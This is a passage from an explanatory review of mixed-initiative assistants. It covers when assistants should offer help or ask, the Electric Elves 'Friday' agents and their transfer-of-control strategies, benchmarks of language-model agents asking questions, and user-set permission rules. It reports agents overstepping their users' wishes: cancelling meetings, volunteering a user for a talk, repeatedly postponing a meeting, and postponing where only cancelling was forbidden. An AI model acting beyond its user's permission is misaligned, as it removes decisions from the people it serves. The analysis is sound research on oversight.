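| When the assistant made the offer | Offers | Opened | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a commit, when the developer saved a finished set of changes | 155 | 52% | not given |
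| After an unclear request to the AI | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After the developer rejected an AI edit | 39 | 31% | 62% |

If the share of offers that people opened is a rough estimate of *p*, the utilities used earlier give a sensible policy, which is to ask after a commit or an unclear request, where *p* is above 0.375, and stay silent after a rejected edit, where *p* is below 0.375. One developer compared the offers after rejected edits to advertising.

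The study can't show that timing alone caused the difference, because the assistant offered different things at different moments. Developers may prefer a review of finished work to another attempt at something they have just refused. Opening an offer is also weaker evidence of benefit than using what it contains, and only 27% of the developers rated the suggestions as reliable.

The developers took an average of 45 seconds to respond to suggested code in conversations the assistant had started, compared with 101 seconds in conversations they had started. Kuo and colleagues take this as a sign that well-timed suggestions fit people's thinking better. The difference could also arise because people start conversations about harder problems. The study did not control for difficulty, and the times cover only suggestions that developers accepted or copied.

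### Help that starts when the person stops

Programming assistants usually vary both the timing of help and its content, which makes it hard to tell which one people are reacting to. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) kept the content the same. In the study, 66 people solved Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid to let a red one out. Whenever the AI helped, it followed the shortest solution from the current position. A third of the people had no help. Another third could press a button to have the AI make some moves. The rest chose in advance how many seconds of inactivity would trigger the AI and how many moves it would then make. Each puzzle started with a budget of $3, which fell by one cent per second and five cents per AI move, and people kept part of what was left as a bonus.

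Help made people's moves more precise, but the three groups made similar progress. The button and timer groups used similar amounts of help. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the AI's helpfulness at 5.0 with the timer and 4.1 with the button, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.097). It became significant only after Luo and colleagues adjusted for how often people had used help, or for how far they had got in the puzzles.

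Those adjustments need caution because the timer or the button could have affected how much help people used and how far they got. Luo and colleagues also compared several kinds of rating. The results are a reasonable hint that people may like help that arrives without their asking, and much better evidence that delivering it this way made little difference to performance.

The timer's help was only partly unrequested, since people had set the timer themselves. This may explain why inactivity worked tolerably well as a signal here and badly in the programming study. Someone who chose ten seconds had told the AI how to interpret a ten-second pause. Pausing also cost money, so people had little reason to think for long.

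Participants disagreed about whether the user or the AI should initiate help. One button user wanted the AI to step in after a period without a decision, while one timer user would have preferred a button. Among those who had played without help, ten of the twelve who planned their moves systematically wanted help only on request, while five of the nine who worked by trial and error preferred it to arrive after failed attempts. These groups are small, but they suggest that a user's way of working may affect the right threshold for offering help as much as the task does. The participants who had played without help also wanted to keep control of more than 80% of the moves, to feel they had solved the puzzle themselves. Horvitz's calculation can include that satisfaction only if someone assigns it a utility.

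### When the utilities are guesses

Designers can't know in advance how much a particular user dislikes interruptions, so LookOut started with default utilities and let users change them or directly set the thresholds for asking and acting. Choosing a threshold implies a judgement about utilities. If the assistant can only act or stay silent, a user who tells it to act only when it is at least 90% sure is treating unwanted help as nine times as bad as missed help.

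Moderate errors in the assistant's utility estimates can lead to only small losses. If the utilities in the table are correct but the assistant believes unwanted help lowers utility by 0.4 instead of 0.8, its threshold for acting falls from 0.53 to 0.36. If it then acts when it is 50% sure that help is wanted, the expected utility is 0.60, compared with 0.65 for staying silent, a loss of only 0.05. At 37%, the loss is about 0.25. Wrong choices near the true threshold matter little because acting and staying silent are almost equally good there.

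Many small errors can still add up to a large nuisance, as they did with Gumbo, an assistant described in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025). Gumbo takes screenshots of the user's activity and has language models turn them into statements about the user, each with a level of confidence. It might infer, for example, that the user is probably going to a friend's wedding in Chicago. A language model then makes suggestions, such as places to hire a suit, and guesses how likely the user is to find each one valuable, along with its benefits and drawbacks. Gumbo feeds these guesses into Horvitz's rule.

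This removes the need to collect utilities from each user before the assistant can start. But too many suggestions sometimes passed the threshold, so the developers had to limit them to one per minute. They attribute the problem to the rule treating each suggestion as independent. A suggestion worth an interruption on its own may not be worth one if the user has just had four others. Better guesses about each suggestion would not fix this, because how disruptive an interruption is depends on the others.

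Gumbo's developers tested it with five people they knew directly or through acquaintances. It watched silently for a day, then made suggestions for four days. Participants rated a quarter of the suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. One participant described a moving plan that took account of their budget, roommate and moving date. The poorer suggestions were often for things the user was already finishing or had already done. In about a fifth of cases, Gumbo suggested something reasonable but failed to carry it out.

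Those failures also affect the threshold for helping. Tang and colleagues show that a fixed threshold on the probability that someone needs help is not generally the best rule, because the value of helping also depends on how well the agent can help. If Gumbo is likely to get a reminder wrong, it should require a higher probability of need before setting one, however much the user needs it.

An agent that learns the utilities from experience lacks some of the evidence it needs. It can record whether the user accepts an offer, but when it stays silent, it usually can't tell whether the user would have wanted help. Tang and colleagues warn that an agent trained on acceptances will favour moments when people readily accept, and may overlook other people who would have benefited. LookOut partly avoided this problem because a user who wanted to schedule something would open the calendar anyway.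 A user who never thinks of the suit hire leaves no such evidence.

As one remedy, Tang and colleagues propose deciding at random, at suitable moments, whether to offer help, and then comparing the results. This would measure what an offer changes, but it means sometimes interrupting people or withholding help for the sake of the experiment. Such evidence is scarce. Of the 13 datasets and studies they compare in detail, 11 measured no outcomes for people, and the other two measured only short-term ones. The existing experiments would not detect that a user who was grateful for an assistant's offers in the first week had tired of them by the third month.

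### What the agent has to observe

Every estimate of *p* depends on evidence about the user, and collecting that evidence is itself an intrusion. LookOut read the user's email and timed how long they spent on each message. If they opened the calendar soon afterwards, it saved the message as an example of one that called for scheduling. On its page for *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Microsoft calls this "streaming supervision", meaning that the user's ordinary activity supplies the training data. This saves the user from answering questions but requires constant observation.

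Gumbo observes far more. Its developers ran the models on their own machines to avoid sending private data to outside companies, and added a filter meant to block information the user would not want kept. In a separate test with 18 people's email, participants still flagged 7 of 180 inferred statements as privacy violations. One participant was surprised to see friends mentioned by name. Those friends had not agreed to be observed, and neither has the client whose lunch invitation the assistant reads. Another participant found that Gumbo had mistaken the contents of a fraudulent email for the participant's own interests, so observing more can also make the estimates worse.

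People's reactions to being watched were not stable. One of Gumbo's five users said they would never have installed it without trusting its developers. Two sometimes forgot it was running, and two wanted to keep using it after the trial and thought about giving it more data. The assistant has no good way to tell whether someone who has stopped noticing the observation has accepted it or merely lost track of it.

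Horvitz's four utilities leave out the loss of privacy, because the agent has already read the email by the time it applies the rule. Tang and colleagues do include it. Using the earlier numbers, suppose 30% of messages call for an appointment, and the assistant knows this but may not read any of them. Its best choice is to stay silent, for an expected utility of 0.79 per message. If reading a message told it exactly what the user wanted, it could always choose correctly, for a utility of 1, so reading is worth at most 0.21 per message. If the loss of privacy matters more than that to the user, the assistant shouldn't read their email, even if its offers would be perfect.

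## When the agent depends too much on the person

An assistant that isn't allowed to read the user's email has to ask more questions, so it depends more on prompt answers. In 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute ran into the problem of unanswered questions while using Electric Elves, the office system mentioned earlier, which the group had built for itself.

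### Agents that waited for an answer

Each member of the group had a personal agent called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes how Friday tracked its user through their calendar, their computer activity and a GPS receiver attached to a Palm handheld computer. It moved meetings when its user was late and took part in auctions to choose the speaker for the weekly research meeting. USC Viterbi's *The Hardest Working Elves in Cyberspace* reports that the team's leader, Milind Tambe, went to the airport to collect a visitor and got stuck in traffic. The GPS data showed that he would miss a meeting, the kind of delay the agents could report to the other participants without his help.

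Friday's hardest regular task was judging whether its user would reach a meeting on time. The user usually knew the answer, but would not have tolerated constant questions, so the first version of Friday learned when to ask. Each time the decision came up, it recorded about a dozen facts, such as the time of the meeting and the number of people attending. It then asked the user what to do and whether it could make such decisions alone in future. A standard learning program called C4.5 turned the answers into two decision trees (branching series of questions), one for choosing the action and one for choosing whether to consult the user. Scerri and colleagues tried this version on five people for two weeks, in the trial described earlier.

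Neither tree covered the case in which the user did not answer. When Friday had learned to ask about a decision, it asked and then waited indefinitely. According to Scerri and colleagues, the other participants would arrive at the meeting room and wait without hearing anything.

The team's first remedy was a time limit. If the user did not reply within five minutes, Friday did whatever the first tree recommended. This helped, but once the agents were running around the clock, they made some serious mistakes:

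- David Pynadath's agent got no reply about the group's weekly research meeting, and cancelled it when the time ran out.
- Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation that he did not want to give. It had drawn too broad a rule from a few examples, and followed that rule when he didn't answer in time.
- Tambe's agent also cancelled a meeting with the director of his division. The cause here was another over-general rule, not the time limit.
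- One agent postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, or about four hours in all. It was applying a learned rule correctly, but the rule ignored the nuisance to everyone else.

The time limit made the agents less dependent on their users without making them better at deciding. Friday asked about the decisions that its user had not wanted it to make alone, so the limit forced it to make those same decisions alone when the user didn't answer in time. This is much like moving from level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the system acts only if the person approves, to level 6, where it acts unless the person objects in time.

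Five minutes was too short for many decisions anyway. Users took an average of five minutes to answer a question on their office computer, an hour on a Palm, and about two days to say whether they wanted to give a presentation. If a reply is equally likely to arrive at any moment, as the team later assumed, 63% of replies from office computers would arrive within five minutes, but only 8% of those from Palms and almost none of those about presentations.

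### Handing over, buying time and taking back

Scerri and colleagues concluded that an agent should not have to choose permanently between asking and acting. They proposed transfer-of-control strategies, sequences of steps that the agent plans in advance. Some steps give the decision to a person or to the agent itself. Others change the agent's arrangements with other people to allow more time, for example by postponing the meeting. The agent works through the sequence until the person or the agent makes the decision. In their notation, H gives control to the human, A gives it to the agent, and D changes the arrangements. The original Friday followed the strategy H, and the time limit changed this to H(5)A. An agent that follows HDA asks the person, postpones the meeting if it gets no reply, and decides for itself if it still gets none.

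Comparing strategies requires four quantities:

- Decision quality, Q(t), is the expected utility of the decision that a given party would make at time t.
- Response probability, P(t), is the probability density of a reply at time t. Adding it up from 0 to t gives the chance of a reply by then.
- Wait cost, W(t), is the total loss from leaving the decision unmade until time t.
- The cost of a delay, C, is what the agent pays for postponing, mainly in inconvenience to others.

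If the agent asks the user and waits for as long as it takes, the expected utility is

EU = ∫₀^∞ P(t) × [Q(t) − W(t)] dt

The integral is the average value of the decision, minus the wait cost, over all the moments at which the reply might come, weighted by how likely each moment is. If the agent takes the decision back at time T, the integral stops at T, and the agent adds the value of its own decision at that point, Q(T) − W(T), multiplied by the chance that no reply has come by T.

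Postponing moves the clock back. If the agent postpones the meeting by v minutes at time d, the total cost of waiting until a later time t becomes

W(d) + [W(t − v) − W(d − v)] + C

W(d) is the loss before the postponement, and the bracket is the loss since then on the new schedule. The agent subtracts the total from the quality of the decision. (Scerri and colleagues reverse two signs of this expression in their running text, but their table of equations has them right.)

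Suppose the user's decision about a meeting is worth 10 points and the agent's is worth 4. The meeting starts in 10 minutes, and waiting loses nothing until then and 2 points a minute afterwards. Replies take 20 minutes on average and their times follow an exponential distribution, so a reply that hasn't arrived yet is equally likely to arrive in any given minute. The agent can postpone the meeting by 15 minutes, which loses 1 point. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a riskier decision, in which the agent's choice is worth −20 points because it might wrongly cancel something important.

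| Strategy | Agent's decision worth 4 | Agent's decision worth −20 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 4 | −20 |
| Ask and wait indefinitely | −14.3 | −14.3 |
| Ask, then decide after 5 minutes | 5.3 | −13.4 |
| Ask, then decide after 10 minutes | 6.4 | −8.2 |
| Ask, postpone at 10 minutes, then decide at 25 | 7.7 | 0.8 |

Waiting indefinitely does badly because there is a 61% chance of no reply before the meeting starts. In those cases the agent can expect to wait another 20 minutes, at a penalty of 2 a minute, so the average penalty is 0.61 × 40, or about 24.3. Taking the decision back at 10 minutes avoids that penalty. The user answers in time in 39% of cases and the agent decides in the rest, so the expected value is 0.39 × 10 + 0.61 × 4, or about 6.4. Postponing the meeting raises the chance of a reply in time to 71%, and the expected value to 8.3 before the penalty for postponing. That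 penalty applies only in the 61% of cases where the agent needs a postponement, which leaves 7.7.

The last column shows why a fixed time limit could work tolerably for routine meetings and still cause disasters. The agent loses little by taking a decision back early if its own choice would be nearly as good as the user's. But when the agent is likely to do real damage, giving the user more time to respond is far more valuable, and postponing is the only strategy in the table with a net benefit.

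The agent should keep waiting only while the expected gain from another minute exceeds the loss. In the first column, each extra minute has about a 5% chance of producing a reply that is worth 6 more than the agent's own decision, a gain of about 0.3. Before the meeting starts, waiting loses nothing, so the agent should wait. Afterwards, each minute of waiting lowers utility by 2, so the agent should stop. If the loss were only 0.2 a minute, the agent should wait indefinitely, with an expected utility of 7.6. Scerri and colleagues show more generally that if the chance of a reply stays constant and the loss per minute does not increase, an agent that was right to hand over the decision has no reason to take it back, however long it has waited.

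The same arithmetic can produce an agent that never stops postponing. If the user still hasn't replied at 25 minutes, waiting another 15 would bring a 53% chance of a reply worth 6 more than the agent's decision, an expected gain of about 3.2 against a penalty of 1. The calculation is the same at 40 and 55 minutes, so an agent that gives every postponement the same penalty will keep postponing until someone answers. People who have already had two postponements are likely to mind the third much more. Scerri and colleagues therefore made the penalty rise with each one, and the later version of Friday could not postpone a meeting more than three times.

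No single strategy is best in every situation. When Scerri and colleagues generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, the best strategy involved more than one transfer of control in 70% of cases. If waiting did very little harm, the agent usually did best to hand the decision to the most capable party and leave it there. If waiting did a lot of harm, the agent did best to give that party a brief chance to decide and then act. Strategies with more transfers were useful mainly between these extremes.

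The model also produced curves similar in shape to those from an earlier experiment by Goodrich and colleagues, in which operators neglected remotely controlled robots for varying lengths of time. Neglect reduced performance less when the robots had more autonomy. This is modest support for the model, because the experiment was already complete and only the shapes of the curves matched.

### Seven months in an office

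A user's chance of replying changes as they move around, so Friday needed to be able to change strategy partway through. The team rebuilt it around a Markov decision process, a model that lists the situations an agent can be in, the actions available in each, the probability of each result, and the rewards and penalties. An algorithm then calculates the best action for every situation. Friday's model had about 2,800 situations for each meeting, which differed in details such as the time, the user's location and whether the user had replied.

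Chalupsky and colleagues give an example of the resulting behaviour. If the user has not arrived five minutes before the meeting, Friday asks what to do. If the user is still absent at the start time, it waits. Five minutes later, it decides on its own to postpone the meeting by 15 minutes.

The team also varied the penalties in the model. As the penalty for postponing rose, Friday asked its user in more situations at first, and then in fewer. It could safely postpone without asking when the penalty was low, and safely rule out postponing when the penalty was very high. It needed the user most in between, where either choice might be a mistake. Raising the penalty for making other people wait had a similar effect, but at the top of that range Friday decided alone, even though it decided badly, because it could not risk a slow reply.

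Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Some users had fewer than 20 meetings and others more than 250. For most users, about half the meetings moved, including regular meetings that did not take place because of travel. The agents usually made at least half these changes on their own. They also chose the speaker without human help in five of seven auctions. The auctions varied so little that the team found it could replace the whole auction decision process with three lines of code that waited for the human team leader and then decided.

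Scerri and colleagues report that none of the earlier disasters recurred. Friday no longer waited indefinitely for users, and its remaining mistakes were mostly minor, such as handing a decision to the user a few minutes too early. Group members now rarely had to email each other about delays. But the agents posted their users' locations on a web page all day, and users felt they had less privacy. They also worried about the security of the credit card numbers that the agents used to order lunch. Some users began arriving a minute or two early, in case their agent mistakenly treated them as late and postponed the meeting.

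The AI Incident Database lists the Electric Elves project as a case of assistants that violated privacy and office norms (*Incident 44*). The team's retrospective, also titled *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), openly discusses what they learned about privacy, adjustable autonomy and social norms. The project was originally about coordination between software agents, and the retrospective describes these other issues as unanticipated.

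The deployment was unusually thorough, but it was not a controlled experiment. The users belonged to the research group, and several had designed the agents. No comparable group worked without Friday, and the team did not measure how much time it saved. The disappearance of the worst mistakes is fairly good evidence for the new method, since its cost estimates directly penalised them, but the team was improving the rest of the system at the same time. The team also assumed that any reply from a user was correct, so the deployment can't show how often asking led to a better decision.

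### Asking only when several options remain plausible

Transfer-of-control strategies need an estimate of how good the agent's own decision would be. A language model can give each option a probability, but these probabilities are often too high or too low. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns them into a rule with a known error rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) applies it to robots. In one example, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a metal bowl and a plastic one. A language model lists the possible next steps and scores them. If only one step scores high enough to be plausible, the robot takes it, and otherwise it asks the person for help.

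The method sets the threshold for "plausible" from past cases. Suppose the calendar assistant has records of 99 decisions, each with the probability it gave to the option the user turned out to want. The designer uses the tenth lowest of these probabilities, say 0.15, as the threshold. For each new decision, the assistant lists every option with a probability of at least 0.15.

This list will include the right option at least 90% of the time, provided that new decisions resemble the old ones. The probability that the assistant gives to the right option is then equally likely to fall into any of the 100 gaps around the 99 old values, and 90 of those gaps are above the tenth-lowest value. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but a model with poor probabilities will produce longer lists and have to ask more often.

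If the client wants to move a meeting, the assistant might give Wednesday a probability of 0.70, Friday 0.20, and all other options a combined 0.10. Two options pass the threshold, so it asks the user to choose between them. For the dental check-up, if it gives next Tuesday a probability of 0.93, only that option passes, so the assistant moves the appointment without asking.

The 90% is an average over all decisions. If the assistant acts alone on half of them, all the errors could fall in that half, and a fifth of its unaided decisions would be wrong. The guarantee fails if the user's habits have changed since the assistant collected its records, or if the model did not include the right option among its candidates.

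The basic rule also doesn't account for what is at stake. The assistant would ask about two equally convenient times for a haircut, but would cancel a client meeting without asking if cancellation were the only option above 0.15. The simpler uncertainty rule discussed at the start has the same weakness. A designer can demand a lower error rate for important decisions, but must still estimate the consequences to know which decisions are important. The rule also doesn't specify how long the assistant should wait for an answer.

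### Whether language-model agents ask too much or too little

Friday's designers had to stop it from waiting too long. Language-model agents more often do the opposite and guess when their instructions are incomplete. Many tests of these agents can't detect this, either because they give complete instructions or because they score only the finished work, in which case an agent that guesses correctly scores as well as one that asks a good question.

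For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and introduced three to five gaps into each one. A gap could be a missing value, an ambiguous request or a contradiction. One task was to count the "quick pit stops" in a set of races, without a definition of "quick". The agents could ask a simulated person questions, but the person answered only questions about the gaps.

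The benchmark scores both kinds of failure. Recall is the share of gaps that the agent resolves by asking, and precision is the share of its questions that are about a gap. The overall score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. An agent that resolved four out of five gaps by asking 50 questions, four of which were about a gap, would have 80% recall, 8% precision and an overall score of 14.5%.

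| Model | Database tasks: recall | Database tasks: precision | Programming tasks: recall | Programming tasks: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 55% | 24% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 54% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 36% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 54% | 35% | 26% |

These leading models of early 2026 asked too few questions, and many of their questions were useless. In six of the eight results, the model left most of the gaps unresolved, and 44% to 74% of its questions did not address a gap. When given all the information, the models completed 67% to 91% of tasks within three attempts, but they completed only 1% to 39% when they had to ask for it.

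Asking everything at the start would not have solved the problem, because the agent had to start work before it could see most of what was missing. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read a database task and ask questions but not look at the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. It does seem possible to train models to ask better questions. After Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, for asking relevant questions, it asked better ones and completed more tasks, including in the kind of work it had not trained on.

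Asking too few questions probably does less harm in ordinary use than on the benchmark. Trinh and colleagues deliberately chose gaps that an agent could not fill by guessing, whereas many gaps in everyday requests have an obvious answer. Each of the altered tasks contains gaps, so the scores also don't measure how often an agent would pester someone whose instructions were already complete.

Many missing facts make no difference to a plan. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents ask about the ones that do. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks in areas such as routing, scheduling and staffing. The agent gets a short request and incomplete records, and can ask an operator who knows what has changed that day. In one task, the agent plans door-to-door rides for two vehicles, and the operator knows that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 and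 vehicle 2 by 10:40. Only the limit on vehicle 1 changes the best plan, although both limits sound equally important.

The benchmark measures how much a fact matters by its minimax regret, which is the smallest worst-case loss among the plans an agent could choose without knowing whether the fact is true. Suppose the assistant doesn't know whether the client is leaving town on Friday. Meeting on Thursday would work either way, but would be slightly inconvenient if the client is staying, a loss of 0.1. Meeting next week would be ideal if the client is staying but impossible if not, a loss of 1. Thursday has the smaller worst-case loss, so the regret is 0.1. If Thursday were ideal in both cases, the regret would be zero and the assistant would have no reason to ask.

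How much a fact matters can depend on what else the agent knows. In the ride-planning task, the 10:00 limit has a regret of 0.353 for an agent that has only the records, but 0.007 for one that knows all the other hidden facts. For a 25-minute limit on each ride, the regret rises from zero to 0.141. Each answer may change which question is worth asking next, so an agent can't rely on a list of important questions fixed at the start.

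Four leading models did poorly at this. Their first plan was unworkable in 5% to 28% of tasks when they received all the facts at the start, and in 58% to 98% when they had to ask for them. They uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the similar-sounding facts that did not. The small difference suggests that they chose questions with little regard to the plan. However, the benchmark counts any fact with regret above zero as relevant. Regret does not account for how likely a fact is or the burden of asking about it, so an agent could sensibly have skipped some of these questions.

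The operators also followed an artificial rule of answering questions about specific things, such as a particular vehicle, but not general ones such as "any other constraints?". A real dispatcher might well have mentioned the 10:00 limit in reply. The rule stops an agent from getting every fact with a single question, but it also excludes one of the most natural ways to ask for help.

Agents often recovered after the operator rejected a plan. In a smaller test with human operators, the share of unworkable plans fell from 33% for the first version to 8% for the last. But this recovery also depends on the person, who has to notice that the plan is wrong instead of answering a question beforehand. After a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated operator. Tests with simulated operators may therefore make recovery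 look easier than it is.

Unhelpful replies also change how long an agent should wait. In the earlier example, suppose the user's reply is worth only 5 instead of 10, because it often leaves out something important. Taking the decision back at 10 minutes is then worth 4.4 and postponing the meeting first is worth 4.1, so the agent should no longer delay everyone for an answer barely better than its own.

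### Several agents and one person

An agent can also ask for information it could have found itself. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rightly asks about the user's preference, but then asks for a ticket number it could have looked up. An agent that treats every uncertainty as a reason to ask will waste the user's time on such questions.

The waste matters more when one person supervises several agents. Scerri and colleagues warned that a user handed many decisions at once is less likely to answer any of them promptly, but they modelled one decision at a time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models the whole queue. Each agent lacks one piece of information. In every period it can search the records, do work that doesn't depend on the answer, or wait, and it can submit its question to the person at any point. The person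 is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. An agent can withdraw its question if it finds the answer before the person replies.

Failed searches make further searching less attractive. Let *p* be the probability that the information is in the records at all, and α the probability that a single search finds it if it is there. After *k* failures, the chance that the next search succeeds is

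pα(1 − α)^k / [1 − p + p(1 − α)^k]

If *p* is 0.8 and α is 0.5, the first search has a 40% chance of success. After two failures, the next search has a 25% chance, and after four it has a 10% chance, so at some point asking the person becomes a better choice than searching again.

An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask sooner, because searching takes time away from that work. It depends on the person for an answer, but unlike the first version of Friday, it can keep working while its question waits in the queue. However, the question may delay another agent that has nothing else to do.

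Wang and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no rule that treats each agent separately can be optimal. Their method calculates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other by sharing the person, then uses these figures to decide which agents should ask and in what order. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its costs were on average within 0.07% of the best possible, and 18% to 31% below those of three common rules for when to ask. It also had the lowest average cost when language-model agents carried out purchasing tasks.

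The method assumes that each search's probability of success is known and that the person's answers are always correct and complete. However, the human operators in Ask2Decide often gave incomplete answers. An agent that gets an incomplete answer may have to ask again, which adds a question to the queue and makes the other agents wait longer.

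## Limits the user sets in advance

An agent that calculates when to ask has to estimate how soon the user will reply, how useful the reply will be and how much harm waiting will do. A user who doubts those estimates can instead give the agent a rule, such as never cancelling a client meeting without asking. Maheswaran, Tambe and colleagues (2003), in *Adjustable Autonomy Challenges in Personal Assistant Agents*, call the first approach agent-based autonomy and the second user-based autonomy. The group knew both approaches well, since Tambe had led Electric Elves and another member, Karen Myers, had helped to develop a language for users' rules.

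### Permission and consultation

Myers and Morley (2001), in *Directing Agent Communities*, describe permission requirements, which make an agent get approval before it takes a certain kind of action, and consultation requirements, which make it leave a certain kind of decision to the person. In their prototype, TIGER, agents that controlled trucks and helicopters gathered information after a simulated hurricane in Central America. One permission requirement made the agents get approval before abandoning any survey task with a priority above 3. A consultation requirement had them consult the human supervisor, when in radio contact, about where to put staging bases.

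Under the permission requirement, the agent has already decided to abandon the survey, and the supervisor can only approve or refuse. The supervisor has more say under the consultation requirement, where the agent knows that it needs a base but the supervisor chooses the place. A calendar assistant would ask "May I move the client to Friday?" under the first requirement and "When would you like to see the client?" under the second. The same distinction appears in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), can either ask the user to confirm an action or return control so that the user can change the action's details.

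Myers and Morley assumed that their agents knew enough to do every task alone, and let them act freely wherever no rule applied. The rules therefore restrict what an agent may decide, whether or not it could decide well. Because the rule about choosing a base applies only "when in radio contact", an agent that can't reach its supervisor chooses the base itself instead of waiting. The first version of Friday did wait for users it couldn't reach.

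If the supervisor refused permission, TIGER moved on to the agent's next-best option and checked whether that needed permission too. It treated abandoning a task, postponing it and handing it back as different actions, so a rule about abandoning did not cover the other two. Similarly, a user who refuses to let an assistant cancel the client meeting might find that the assistant has postponed it for a month, because no rule covered postponing.

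### How a prohibition spreads backward

Electric Elves also let users add rules. Scerri and colleagues explain that users knew things about their own habits that they would have struggled to express as probabilities and rewards, and that an agent might have needed many interactions to learn. Some users forbade their agents to move meetings to noon because they wanted to have lunch. Users could also make their agent, Friday, ask them whenever they were in their office at the time of a meeting, since they knew they would always answer there.

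A user can forbid a state, such as a meeting at noon, or an action in a particular state, such as deciding without asking. The agent must then have zero probability of ever reaching that state or taking that action there. This can rule out actions the user never mentioned. For example, if the user tells a calendar assistant never to hold Thursday's client meeting at noon and never to cancel it, the assistant also can't postpone the meeting when doing so might leave noon as the only available time.

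1. The assistant may not move the meeting to noon, because this would lead directly to a forbidden state.
2. Suppose the meeting loses its room while the user is on a plane, and the only free room is at noon. The assistant could only move the meeting to noon or cancel it, and the user has forbidden both. It must therefore avoid getting into this situation at all.
3. On Wednesday, a colleague offers to swap rooms. There is a 5% chance that the swap will fall through and leave the meeting without a room, so the assistant has to refuse.

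An agent that only maximizes expected utility might accept the swap. If the swap has a 95% chance of success, worth 2, and a 5% chance of losing the room, worth −20, its expected utility is 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 20 = 0.9. Refusing would be better only if the loss exceeded 38. A prohibition works like an infinite loss, which outweighs any benefit, however unlikely the loss is. Friday's designers limited postponements the same way, by making the penalty for a fourth one infinite.

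The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the agent's model of the world. If the model wrongly leaves out the possibility that room swaps fall through, the assistant will accept the swap and may then have to break one of the rules.

Users of Electric Elves could also require a state or an action, which the agent then had to be certain to reach or perform eventually. For example, if the user required that the client receive an agenda, the assistant couldn't choose any course on which the agenda might never go out. Such rules can easily leave an agent with nothing it may do. Myers and Morley (2002), in *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance*, give the example of a rule to take on any medical emergency that affects more than five people. If every vehicle is busy when one occurs, the agent can only ignore it, which the rule forbids. In their solution, the agent either drops the rule or changes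 what it is already doing, for instance by freeing a vehicle. They note that permission and consultation requirements can't conflict in this way, presumably because an agent with two reasons to ask the user is still able to ask.

### Learning how much autonomy the user allows

Rules fixed in advance may be stricter than necessary. A new user might sensibly require approval for every change, and find six months later that they have never refused to move a dental check-up. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, describe agents that learn from such a record. A competence-aware system chooses a level of autonomy together with each action:

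| Level | Who acts | What the agent can learn from |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | The person | – |
| Verified | The agent, after the person approves | Approval or refusal |
| Supervised | The agent, while a person can step in | An override, or none |
| Unsupervised | The agent, alone | – |

For each situation and action, the system keeps a list of permitted levels of autonomy and an estimate of how likely the person is to approve, refuse or override. It then finds the plan with the lowest expected penalty, which includes the person's effort. Suppose asking the user to approve a calendar change has a penalty of 3. Making the change and then telling the user has a penalty of 1 for reading the notice, plus 10 if they have to undo the change. If the user undoes a share *q* of these changes, acting first has an expected penalty of 1 + 10*q*, which is less than 3 when *q* is below 0.2. A user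 who undoes one in ten changes to dental appointments would therefore be better off if the assistant made those changes without asking first.

The system must get the person's approval before trying a level of autonomy that is not on the list of permitted levels. Basich and colleagues call this gated exploration. They suggest starting with strict limits where failure would have serious consequences and looser limits elsewhere.

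They tested the method on a simulated robot that delivered packages around a campus and had to learn which doors and crossings it could handle. At first, it asked for approval for 46% of its actions and took 42% unsupervised. After 150 deliveries, it no longer asked for approval, took 88% of its actions unsupervised and left the rest to a person. Learning this took about 275 pieces of feedback, all from help the person was giving anyway.

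The simulated person gave consistent feedback, and Basich and colleagues prove that the system reaches the best level only if feedback eventually settles into a stable pattern. They also consider a robot that can't see why the person approves. If a robot can push doors open but not pull them, and can't tell the two kinds apart, correct feedback will appear random. The robot will end up asking more often than necessary, which is inefficient but fairly safe.

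Careless feedback is more dangerous because it pushes the system towards more autonomy. Suppose a quarter of the assistant's changes are unwanted, but the user only skims the notices and catches one mistake in five. The assistant then records overrides for 5% of its changes and estimates the cost of acting first at 1.5. The true cost is at least 3.5, because an unnoticed mistake does at least as much harm as one the user undoes. Gated exploration offers little protection because the assistant asks the same inattentive user for more autonomy. Basich and colleagues expect early errors in feedback to matter less as people get to know the system. But if familiarity makes people less careful, their feedback may settle into consistent, unthinking approval.

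*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approval as a lasting preference, because people may click "allow" out of habit, fatigue or a wish to keep working. Systems that predict permissions have the same difficulty. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a model that predicted users' data-sharing decisions with 85% accuracy, and 94% when it was confident. Such accuracy would spare people many questions, but it only measures agreement with users' decisions, so a model that learned from careless decisions could score just as well by repeating them.

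### How carefully people approve

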